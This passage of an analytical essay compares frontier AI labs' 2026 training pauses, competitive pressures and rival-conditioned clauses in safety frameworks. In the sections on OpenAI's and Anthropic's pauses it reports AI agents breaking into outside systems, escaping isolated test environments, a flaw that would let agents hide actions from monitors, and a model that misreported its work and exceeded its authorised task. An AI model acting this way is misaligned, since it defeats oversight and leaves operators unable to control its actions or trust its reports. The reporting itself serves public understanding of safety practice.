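In *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI, Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

Epoch's published estimates are broadly similar. In October 2025, it estimated that open-weight models were about three months behind the best models on average. In January 2026, it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. GLM-5.3's eight-month lag on a single skill falls within that range, though Epoch's estimates are averages over many skills and predate Mythos.

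The order at the top also changes. In April 2026, models from Google and OpenAI shared first place on Artificial Analysis's index with 57 points, while Anthropic's best public model had 53 and Meta's had 52. Late in the year, Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* ranked the company's new model third. Public rankings leave out models that labs withhold, so they understate the leader's advantage when the leader is withholding one. The most capable model in April was probably Mythos, which the index didn't include.

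A few months can still matter a good deal. AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and both Mythos and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. At the February rate, the best model can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long after four months. If a lab with a four-month lead delays for four months, the public therefore has a noticeably weaker model during that time.

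### OpenAI pauses in August

OpenAI stopped some of its research immediately after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. It was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which it restarted on 28 August.

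A second worry arose at the same time. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for hacking in OpenAI's safety framework. Axios wrote in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI might be the first frontier lab to commit to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risk.

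The slowdown was partial. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued. On 3 September, six days after restarting the large run, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. According to Axios' *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026), Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run so far, which used more than 100,000 chips. The paused run was for later versions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release but doesn't say by how long, so outsiders can't compare the delay with OpenAI's lead.

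OpenAI used the time to cut risky experiments off from the internet and from one another, extend its monitoring and strengthen alignment training. It then tested whether models would attack surrounding computer systems instead of solving a very hard task, as its agents had done in July. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried this in 56% of tests without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into forbidden hacking work, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI ran these tests itself. It also credits alignment projects that began long before the two-week pause, so the results don't show how much the pause achieved.

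Monitoring, one of the new safeguards, may slow OpenAI more than the pause did. It adds about 20% to the computing power that the monitored work needs, so the same chips do about a sixth less of that work, a loss of about two months' work over a year. A pause gives rivals a one-time gain, but a rival that doesn't monitor its models avoids this slowdown every day.

There is little sign that rivals rushed to take advantage in August. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the labs to racing drivers slowing down under a caution flag. OpenAI and Anthropic had both held models back, and he thought Google had fallen behind again. The chief executives of Microsoft and Amazon had said they were content to let others lead, but their companies own large stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic and so stand to gain if those labs lead.

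Anthropic made Mythos generally available in June, before OpenAI slowed down. OpenAI was reacting to an accident on its own machines and to Astra's test results, so the sequence doesn't mean that Anthropic's restraint persuaded it. Siegler also mentions less flattering explanations for the slowdown, such as a shortage of computing power or a wish to control spending before going public.

### OpenAI pauses again and shelves a model

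In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days, resuming both on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found ways to reach the internet and to communicate when they were supposed to be isolated. They also found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data, that could let an attacker run programs on other people's computers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers have since released corrected versions. Rivals can't cancel out that benefit by training faster, and some may be using the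 corrected software.

It is less clear how well OpenAI repaired its own systems. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had reviewed them earlier in the year and found several weaknesses. One would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told both organisations that it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards on its public products, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

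The pause didn't interrupt sales. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that OpenAI launched two models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before 28 September. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, but this can't have been a response, because a lab needs far longer than 11 days to build a model.

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October and build it into ChatGPT. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor (cited in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests it didn't accurately report what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without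 checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said there is a trade-off in "anything regarding safety and alignment".

The replacement argument is weak here. Customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI gave up only an improvement. Many of them wouldn't have wanted an assistant that misreports its own work, and OpenAI may have protected its reputation by withholding the model. A rival could replace the withheld model by releasing an equally capable one with the same faults. But if the rival's model stayed within its instructions, customers would get the capability without the danger that worried OpenAI.

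### Anthropic postpones a training run

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said no particular incident had prompted it, and that Anthropic would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", so he presents the delay as slowing down while the race continues.

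UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes how Anthropic says it is using the pause. Dozens of engineers have moved from making models more capable to working on safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are following. The company has begun training sensitive models on isolated groups of computers, to make them harder to steal, and has fixed more than 18,000 internal security flaws. Smaller experiments continue, and Amodei acknowledges that they will make up some of the lost time, though by no means all. The next model should therefore arrive less than six weeks late if training starts in January.

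If Anthropic is in front, a lead of a few months would be enough for the delay to count in full.

Six weeks also represents more progress than it did a year ago. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. At twice the speed, losing six weeks means losing as much progress as the company made in three months the year before. If its rivals have sped up as much, the same holds for them, and a lead of a given number of weeks also represents more progress.

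Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the delay. Tech Trenches points out that outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see when training begins. Anthropic had also mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus for its stock-market listing. Because a false statement there carries legal risk, Tech Trenches accepts that the company did change its schedule. The prospectus makes it unlikely that the delay was a complete invention, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic would otherwise have been ready to start in November.

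The delay hardly hurt Anthropic's current business. The company released two new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, though it is holding some newer ones back from general release until it has better filters against misuse. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Index funds had to buy them that day, so the essay may not explain much of the rise, but investors evidently didn't regard the delay as a serious loss. If the delay does hurt Anthropic, the harm will appear later in 2027, when the next model would otherwise already have been on sale.

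Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research that makes later models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. The rule is meant to slow a loop in which each model speeds up the development of the next.

METR's estimates allow a rough calculation of how much the rule could slow Anthropic down. About 80% of the doubling in speed probably came from Anthropic's use of its own AI, so without any AI help its progress would be about 40% slower. Losing all that help for 14 days would set Anthropic back about six days. But the rule bans only the newest model, and Anthropic's researchers can keep using the previous one, so the delay would be smaller. A rival would gain a few days at most with each generation of models.

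The rule is as hard to check as the postponed training run. Amodei suggests an outside evaluator could judge which work counts as safety research. Tech Trenches objects that Amodei doesn't say anyone will check the 14 days or publish a record of which projects used the new model.

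## How competition makes rival labs alike

When Google dropped its promises about weapons and surveillance in 2025, it had come to behave more like competitors that already sold to the military, though no rival had pushed it out of the market. Any restrained lab could change in the same way without losing customers. Economists explain this kind of convergence by which firms survive and who ends up controlling them, while sociologists explain it by the governments, suppliers and professions that firms have in common.

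### Selection by survival

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the economist Armen Alchian argued that a market can fill up with profitable firms even if no manager knows how to make a profit. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they had picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. Travellers on the other roads run out of fuel, so before long everyone still moving is on that one, and an observer might mistake their luck for good planning.

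On this view, a lab's motives don't matter. If only the cautious labs run out of money, the field becomes hastier even though nobody has changed their mind. Imitation speeds this up, because managers who can't tell why a rival succeeded will copy whatever it seems to be doing.

The condition for survival is fairly loose, though. Alchian's firms need to make a profit, but it doesn't have to be the largest possible, and they only have to do better than their actual rivals. Selection also works on whole firms, so a lab with an excellent coding product can keep a costly safety policy for years.

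Some Chinese labs are much more like Alchian's travellers. Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard* describes how new American export rules affect companies of different sizes. Tencent, which has plenty of other income, has said it will train its models more slowly. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai make no profit and must keep releasing models to raise money, so the same slowdown could put them out of business. If the board of one of these small labs chose restraint, the lab might fail before anyone copied it.

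### Anthropic's growth while it held back

Anthropic filed its S-1 prospectus with the American securities regulator on 26 October 2026. In the risk section, it warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", as quoted by Tech Trenches. It also told investors that pausing training could delay revenue and leave it behind its rivals, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. In an earlier, confidential version, reported by Wang and Soni (2026) in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*, Anthropic called the returns on its safety spending unclear and described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as inherent to staying at the frontier.

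Companies list risks like these partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings show that Anthropic thinks restraint could hurt its business, but not how much. The accounts are more informative. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, compared with $2.5 billion a year earlier. Anthropic kept Mythos from the general public until June, yet figures in Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* imply that its second-quarter revenue was almost two and a half times its first-quarter revenue.

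Anthropic also had large cash reserves. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts its cash and short-term investments at $131.8 billion at the end of September, before the listing on 19 November raised another $81.3 billion, nearly all of which went to the company.

By a rough calculation, a short delay would do little to threaten a company in this position. Revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, to about $17 billion. If postponing a model by six weeks delayed all of that growth by six weeks, revenue on any given date would be about 16% lower, or $2.8 billion a quarter. This probably overstates the loss, since older models would still attract customers, and even this loss is small compared with the company's cash. Safety research also takes up little of the company's capacity. Anthropic said that it used about 6% of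 the computing power for AI research in a sample week in July, so a rival that did none would have only about 6% more for everything else.

Competition has therefore not eliminated a lab that claims to be restrained. It is much less clear whether a lab could survive a lot of restraint, because Anthropic's delays lasted weeks or months, and demand was growing so fast that a lab could lose ground to its rivals and still multiply its sales. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic did lose ground in the third quarter, citing several Claude models that people disliked and the strength of OpenAI's Astra. If he is right, customers reacted within months to a relatively weak product, and a lab whose restraint left it a year behind would presumably suffer far more.

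Anthropic's own contracts could also make selection harsher later. By November it had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, which equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата*, citing Reuters, reports that about 80% of an earlier total of $518 billion was in contracts that Anthropic can't cancel or must pay for even if it doesn't use the capacity. Pausing a training run therefore saves little money, although Anthropic can use the idle chips to serve customers. It can afford a six-week delay, but it has to keep growing for years to pay these bills.

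Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic won't slow down on its own and that it expects to lose to rivals unless it automates much of its research. Yet in the same document, Anthropic disclosed a training delay that didn't depend on any rival delaying too.

### When control passes to people who care less

A firm that survives can still change when its owners change. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales described an *amoral drift*, in which control of a company passes to people who value profit more than its earlier owners did.

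Suppose shares in a cautious lab are worth $100, and would be worth $120 if the lab dropped its precautions. A bidder who intends to drop them offers $110 a share. Each current shareholder would give up the extra $10 a share to keep the lab cautious if the decision were theirs alone. But each owns too little of the company to decide the outcome, so each may as well take the money. The bid succeeds although most of the sellers dislike the result. Participants in the group version of the mouse experiment faced a similar choice.

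Anthropic has made this route very difficult. Its seven co-founders jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the ordinary vote, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. Mowshowitz adds that Google and Amazon, two of the largest shareholders, receive non-voting shares. Employees vote on some special matters, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, which gives more say to people who won't personally keep the gains. This arrangement is imperfect, since the charities also benefit when the share price rises.

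The company's governance structure protects it from outsiders more than from its own leaders. As Mowshowitz reads it, the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, which takes over only once enough founders have left. He thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If the founders came to care more about winning, public shareholders couldn't stop them and would have little reason to try.

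Drift can also happen through resignations. Contrary Research traces the split that produced Anthropic to disagreements over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. People who worried about commercial influence left, and those who stayed were presumably more comfortable with it on average. But the people who left founded another mission-bound lab, so the field as a whole may not have become less careful. According to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, Anthropic itself warns in its prospectus that competitive pressure, the departure of senior staff or rapid growth could pull it away from its mission.

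Before the listing, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value Anthropic's shares less because it is a public benefit corporation. The shares sold for $83, above the planned range of $70 to $78, and opened at $111.50. Investors bought them despite the structure, though they might have paid more for an ordinary company with the same products.

On the day of Anthropic's listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over safety and said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). The shares had jumped by a third that day, which made the promise easy to make. A delay that investors disliked would be a better test, particularly because many employees now own shares whose price they can watch every day.

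### Shared suppliers, customers and staff

*The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), by the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell, examines why organisations in the same field become similar even when similarity doesn't make them more efficient. They called this *institutional isomorphism* and described three causes. Coercive pressure comes from governments and from other organisations that a firm depends on. Mimetic pressure leads organisations to copy others when nobody is sure what works. Normative pressure comes from professions, whose members learn the same methods and take them from one employer to the next.

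They predicted more similarity in a field whose members all rely on the same few sources of vital resources. Frontier AI fits this description well. Chipmakers and technology companies, including Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft, bought $26 billion of Anthropic shares in a private sale alongside the listing. Amazon and Google each own a stake worth more than $100 billion at the offer price. In 2025, 47% of Anthropic's revenue came through those two companies' cloud platforms.

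Anthropic rents chips from a rival, SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models. It has agreed to pay about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. SpaceX may also be one of Anthropic's biggest customers. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* reports that two clients, which many people believe to be SpaceX and Microsoft, provide about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue.

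It's unclear whether these ties encourage haste or caution. A cloud company with its own models could give those models better prices or more computing power if Anthropic fell behind, a risk the prospectus lists, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. But an investor with stakes in two labs loses less when one pauses, because some of that lab's customers go to the other. Suppliers whose contracts Anthropic can't cancel still get paid during a pause.

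Governments can also push labs towards either permissiveness or caution. The Pentagon used its contracts to push several labs towards the same permissive terms. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead other customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. One buyer's pressure can therefore lead to pressure from other customers, even those who don't object to the lab's policies. A government requirement that every lab take the same precautions would push labs just as hard towards caution.

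Copying probably encourages haste, because labs can imitate only what they can see. They publish results on many of the same benchmarks, so a lab that is behind at coding knows it within days and has a clear target. There is no regularly published ranking of how well labs protect their models from theft. A restricted release is easier to see and copy, but OpenAI may have planned one for its cybersecurity product because it saw the same danger as Anthropic, rather than to copy it.

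Staff carry habits with them when they change jobs. In 2023 Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* described Claude as very similar to OpenAI's GPT models, and called this unsurprising because all of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI. But people also choose employers that suit them. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling highly capable AI, moved to Anthropic in 2024 after complaining that OpenAI was putting products before safety. Moves like his make the two labs' methods more alike, but they can also widen the difference in their attitudes to risk.

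### Whether safety practices have converged

If competition were making careful labs more like careless ones, the grades of the safest labs should fall towards those of the rest. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asks a panel of experts to grade companies for its AI Safety Index. An A is worth 4 points and an F can be close to zero.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 |
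|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) |
| Google DeepMind | C− (1.76) | C (2.08) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D (1.17) |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D (1.10) |
| Z.ai | F (0.62) | D (1.12) |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D (1.02) |

The gap between Anthropic and Google DeepMind shrank from 0.88 points to 0.59 because Google DeepMind improved and Anthropic's score stayed the same. Z.ai and DeepSeek also rose, while xAI and Meta hardly moved. This looks more like followers catching up than the leader getting worse, and selection can't explain it, since none of these companies failed. No company got more than a D in either edition for its plans to control AI that surpasses people.

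Five months is a short time, however. The panel also relies heavily on published documents, so a company can raise its grade by publishing more without changing what it does. Rankings also depend on the method used. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates risk management, placed Google DeepMind slightly below Meta in July 2025, whereas the Index placed it well above.

AI companies seem to be becoming less open about their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored companies on how much they disclose, and the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40, though part of the fall may be due to new questions and newly included companies. The five scored companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, ended up in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a low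 score but have little incentive to lead. Pressure to copy rivals would produce this clustering, and it holds back the most open labs as well as making the most secretive ones more open.

Anthropic has also loosened some of its promises. In 2023 it said it would define the fourth level of its safety standards by the time it had a model that needed the third. When it released Claude Opus 4, its first third-level model, in May 2025, its policy contained only part of that definition, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had already changed how the levels worked. Yet its conduct became more careful in the same month the weaker promise came to light, because it released the model with the strictest safeguards it had used so far.

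Jared Kaplan argued at the time that if Anthropic could restrain itself without losing money, it might improve safety practices across the industry, as TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic* reported. The first part of his argument has held up well. Anthropic's revenue was then just over $2 billion a year, and by the third quarter of 2026 it was earning about eight times that in three months. The grades from later in 2025 are consistent with safety practices improving across the industry, but they don't show that Anthropic's example caused other labs to improve.

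The best outside evidence for 2026 comes from inspections of individual labs, which are harder to compare than grades. METR reviewed OpenAI's safeguards with Redwood Research and spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, mainly measuring the speed of its research. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, declared that Anthropic is not a safe lab, but campaigners' verdicts are a poor substitute for comparing labs on the same tests.

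The labs' own accounts suggest some convergence towards caution. OpenAI paused training after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic suspended some security tests and paused its riskier reinforcement learning after four of its models got out of test environments and into real computer systems, where they stayed for 10 to 34 hours at a time. Each company was reacting to its own accident, so they may have become more alike without copying each other, because they build similar systems that fail in similar ways. In the same year Anthropic gave up its promise to pause if it lacked proper safeguards, so the labs may be becoming more cautious in practice even as their promises weaken.

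An accident at one lab can also hurt the others commercially. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation that would damage the company's business. Anthropic therefore has a financial reason to want its competitors to be careful, and to share precautions with them even while competing for customers.

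## Promises that depend on what rivals do

An accident at one lab can damage all of them, so each has a reason to care how the others behave. Several labs have charters or safety frameworks that contain *rival-conditioned clauses*, which are promises whose force depends on what competitors do. Some let a lab relax when a rival is careless. Others oblige it to do more when its rivals are careful, or to hold back when it is so far ahead that nobody could quickly replace it.

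### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

The oldest of these clauses is in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI feared that the last stage of building AGI would become a race with no time for safety precautions, so it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

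If a lab simply stops, any rival can take its place. Under the Charter, OpenAI would instead choose its replacement, picking a project it considered careful. This keeps the rival's danger per unit low in the earlier formula for total danger, so even full replacement would do little harm. A reckless third lab wouldn't defeat the purpose of the promise either, because OpenAI would help the careful project stay ahead of it.

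The promise is hard to trigger, though. OpenAI would have to forecast another company's progress and decide that the company shared its values. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they disagreed with its direction, so neither company seems likely to decide that the other shares its values. OpenAI also says in the same Charter that it must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to influence how AGI affects society, which gives it a continuing reason to compete.

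In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), set out a new list of principles in April 2026 that doesn't mention the promise. He expects periods in which OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further, but this is a forecast with no stated trigger. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. This overstates the change, because OpenAI still publishes the Charter with the promise in it, and Altman doesn't withdraw it. But a rival would be unwise to rely on a promise missing from OpenAI's current principles.

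### Relaxing when a rival is careless

The second version of OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), allows the company to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the risks have changed, and then publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It must also judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

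Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. One worry is that a single careless lab could drag the others down to its level. The last condition requires OpenAI to stay more protective than the rival but sets no minimum margin. Suppose OpenAI's filters block 95% of requests for help with a weapon and a rival's block 40%. OpenAI could drop to 41% and still meet that condition. The condition about overall risk would have to prevent such a drop, and OpenAI itself estimates that risk.

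The clause makes more sense for filters against misuse than for accidents inside a lab, because an attacker can avoid one company's filters by going to another company. A rival's carelessness doesn't make OpenAI's own agents less likely to escape. In the earlier example of three labs, one reckless lab only roughly halved what a careful lab added to the chance of a catastrophe.

Two other labs published frameworks with similar language in February 2025. Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the measures in its framework may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones. Meta's thresholds depend on whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a danger that people could already create with another company's model counts for less.

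In May 2026, OpenAI still called the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). By August it was rewriting the document because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds it had first set out there, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The rewrite could keep, tighten or drop the clause about rivals.

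### How Anthropic's pause commitment ended

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has contained both kinds of clause. In the first version, from September 2023, the company committed to pause scaling its models or delay deploying them whenever it couldn't keep up with the safety procedures they required. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, describes the policy's one narrow exception. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help with the defence.

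The second version, from October 2024, had a much broader exception. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another frontier developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world. The reasoning was that Anthropic would then add little to the danger. If it did lower its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and invest significantly in persuading the American government to regulate.

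This exception was in a footnote. In the opening lines of the May 2025 version, Anthropic still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Someone who read only those lines would have thought the promise was unconditional.

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the commitment. Anthropic wrote in the new policy that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it had not needed the exception. It could have kept the old promise until a careless rival gave it reason to use the exception. Williams and Freund think that would have been worse, because Anthropic would have been tempted to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. They also report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, argued that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare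 that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one meant very costly safeguards or even a pause.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, and it promises that its protections against chemical and biological weapons will stay at least as strong as they are now, whatever its rivals do. But it moved stronger measures, such as security good enough to stop foreign states from stealing its models, to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. Williams and Freund describe this as a change of baseline, from strong safeguards that Anthropic could lower if rivals were careless to weaker ones that it will raise if rivals raise theirs too or if it has a clear lead.

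### The three scenarios in Appendix A

The new conditional promises are in an appendix to the policy, which Anthropic last revised in July 2026 as part of version 3.4. They cover three scenarios:

- **Anthropic has a clear lead.** It has a highly capable model, or will imminently have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It will then delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
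- **Competitors have strong safeguards.** Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make such an argument. It will then match or exceed their overall efforts to reduce risk, and delay its own highly capable models until it does.
- **A rival finds a cheap improvement.** Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguard is significantly better than its own, and could adopt it at a similar or lower cost. It will then make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

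Both promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines very strictly. Either its models would have to be able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress would have to accelerate dramatically, probably because of automated research. Dramatic acceleration means progress at least twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, with more acceleration likely to follow.

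This second test may soon be met, given METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed within a year, mostly because of its own AI. But METR looked at well-specified tasks, whereas the policy refers to AI capabilities as a whole. Anthropic has also revised the threshold twice since February. In July it specified that a speedup from AI research tools doesn't count as a dramatic acceleration if other factors offset it and the overall rate of progress stays constant.

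### Applying the promises to four situations

The combinations are easier to follow with the outcomes side by side:

| Situation | Must Anthropic delay? | What else it promises |
|---|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model and no rival is close | Yes, until it can make a strong safety argument or its lead is gone | Nothing further |
| Rivals are close, and all of them can show strong safeguards | Yes, until it does at least as well as they do | Nothing further |
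| Rivals are close, and one of them is careless | No | An effort to copy cheap improvements from the careful rivals |
| Nobody has a highly capable model, and a rival finds a better safeguard that costs no more | No | An effort to match it |

The promise that covers a clear lead fits the earlier arithmetic, because Anthropic would have to delay only while it was ahead, when a delay counts in full. If it led by three months and stopped considering the lead significant once it shrank to one month, it would delay for up to two months.

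The third situation is probably the usual one. Amodei says that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will seldom have a long lead. When several rivals are close, one careless company is enough to cancel the duty to match the others. Suppose four competitors are close and each has an 80% chance of being able to show strong safeguards. If those chances are independent, there is only a 41% chance that all four can. The real figure could be higher because the labs' practices tend to move together, but Anthropic would also need strong evidence about every one of them.

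Anthropic could then go ahead with a model even if it thought the risk from systems like its own was high. It publishes risk reports every three to six months, so the full report on a model may come out after its release. If Anthropic justified going ahead partly by the risks that other companies' models pose, it would have to compare its capabilities and safeguards with its competitors' in the report, and explain the benefits of continuing and what it had done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison with rivals played a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would both have to approve the report, which the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy can ordinarily approve themselves. These rules make going ahead more awkward and more visible, but they don't require Anthropic to wait.

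Version 3.0 could be read to mean that Anthropic would pause only in the two scenarios that require it. Anthropic (2026) clarified in the April 2026 notes to version 3.1 that it remained free to pause whenever it thought that appropriate. The appendix now adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too. Anthropic used this freedom when it postponed a training run in November 2026, but a competitor can't plan around a pause that Anthropic may or may not choose.

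In June 2026 Anthropic also offered to slow down if other labs did. Like the promise to match careful competitors, this offer has no effect until another lab acts.

### Who decides whether a clause applies

In every one of these clauses, the lab that made the promise also judges whether its conditions hold.

| Clause | What outsiders can observe | Effect of one careless rival |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's promise to assist a careful project | Very little, since it depends on a forecast and on the project's values | None, if the careful project is close enough to AGI |
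| OpenAI's permission to relax | The rival's release, and some of its safeguards | Enough to trigger it |
| Anthropic's 2024 exception (now removed) | Released models, but not a rival that is "about to" pass a threshold | Enough to trigger it |
| Anthropic's duty to delay when it has a clear lead | Released models, but not those that rivals keep private | Ends the duty if that rival is close |
| Anthropic's duty to match careful rivals | Published safeguards, but little of what happens inside a lab | Cancels the duty to delay |
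| Anthropic's duty to copy a cheap improvement | The improvement, if the rival publishes it | None |

OpenAI's permission to relax has the clearest trigger, because people can test a released model. The triggers for Anthropic's two promises to delay are much harder to see. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models for about two months before it announced one, and a competitor could easily have believed it was ahead during that time. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies and will have to use its best judgment.

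The default in cases of doubt therefore matters a great deal. OpenAI has to confirm that the risks have changed before it relaxes its stricter safeguards, so they stay in place if it can't tell. Anthropic has promised to delay only when it has clear evidence that rivals are far behind or strong evidence that they are careful, and otherwise it may carry on. Outside evaluators with access to several labs could supply that evidence. Without them, the promise to match careful rivals may never apply, even if every lab is in fact careful.

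The promise to match competitors is also ambiguous. Anthropic says it will meet or exceed the posture of "these competitors", but doesn't specify whether that means the best of them or their average. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz interprets a similar remark by Jared Kaplan as a promise to be as responsible as the least responsible major rival. That reading of the text seems too harsh, since a lab that only equalled the weakest of several competitors wouldn't have met the standard of the rest. It more accurately describes what happens when one rival is careless, because the duty to delay then disappears.

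### If every lab made the same promise

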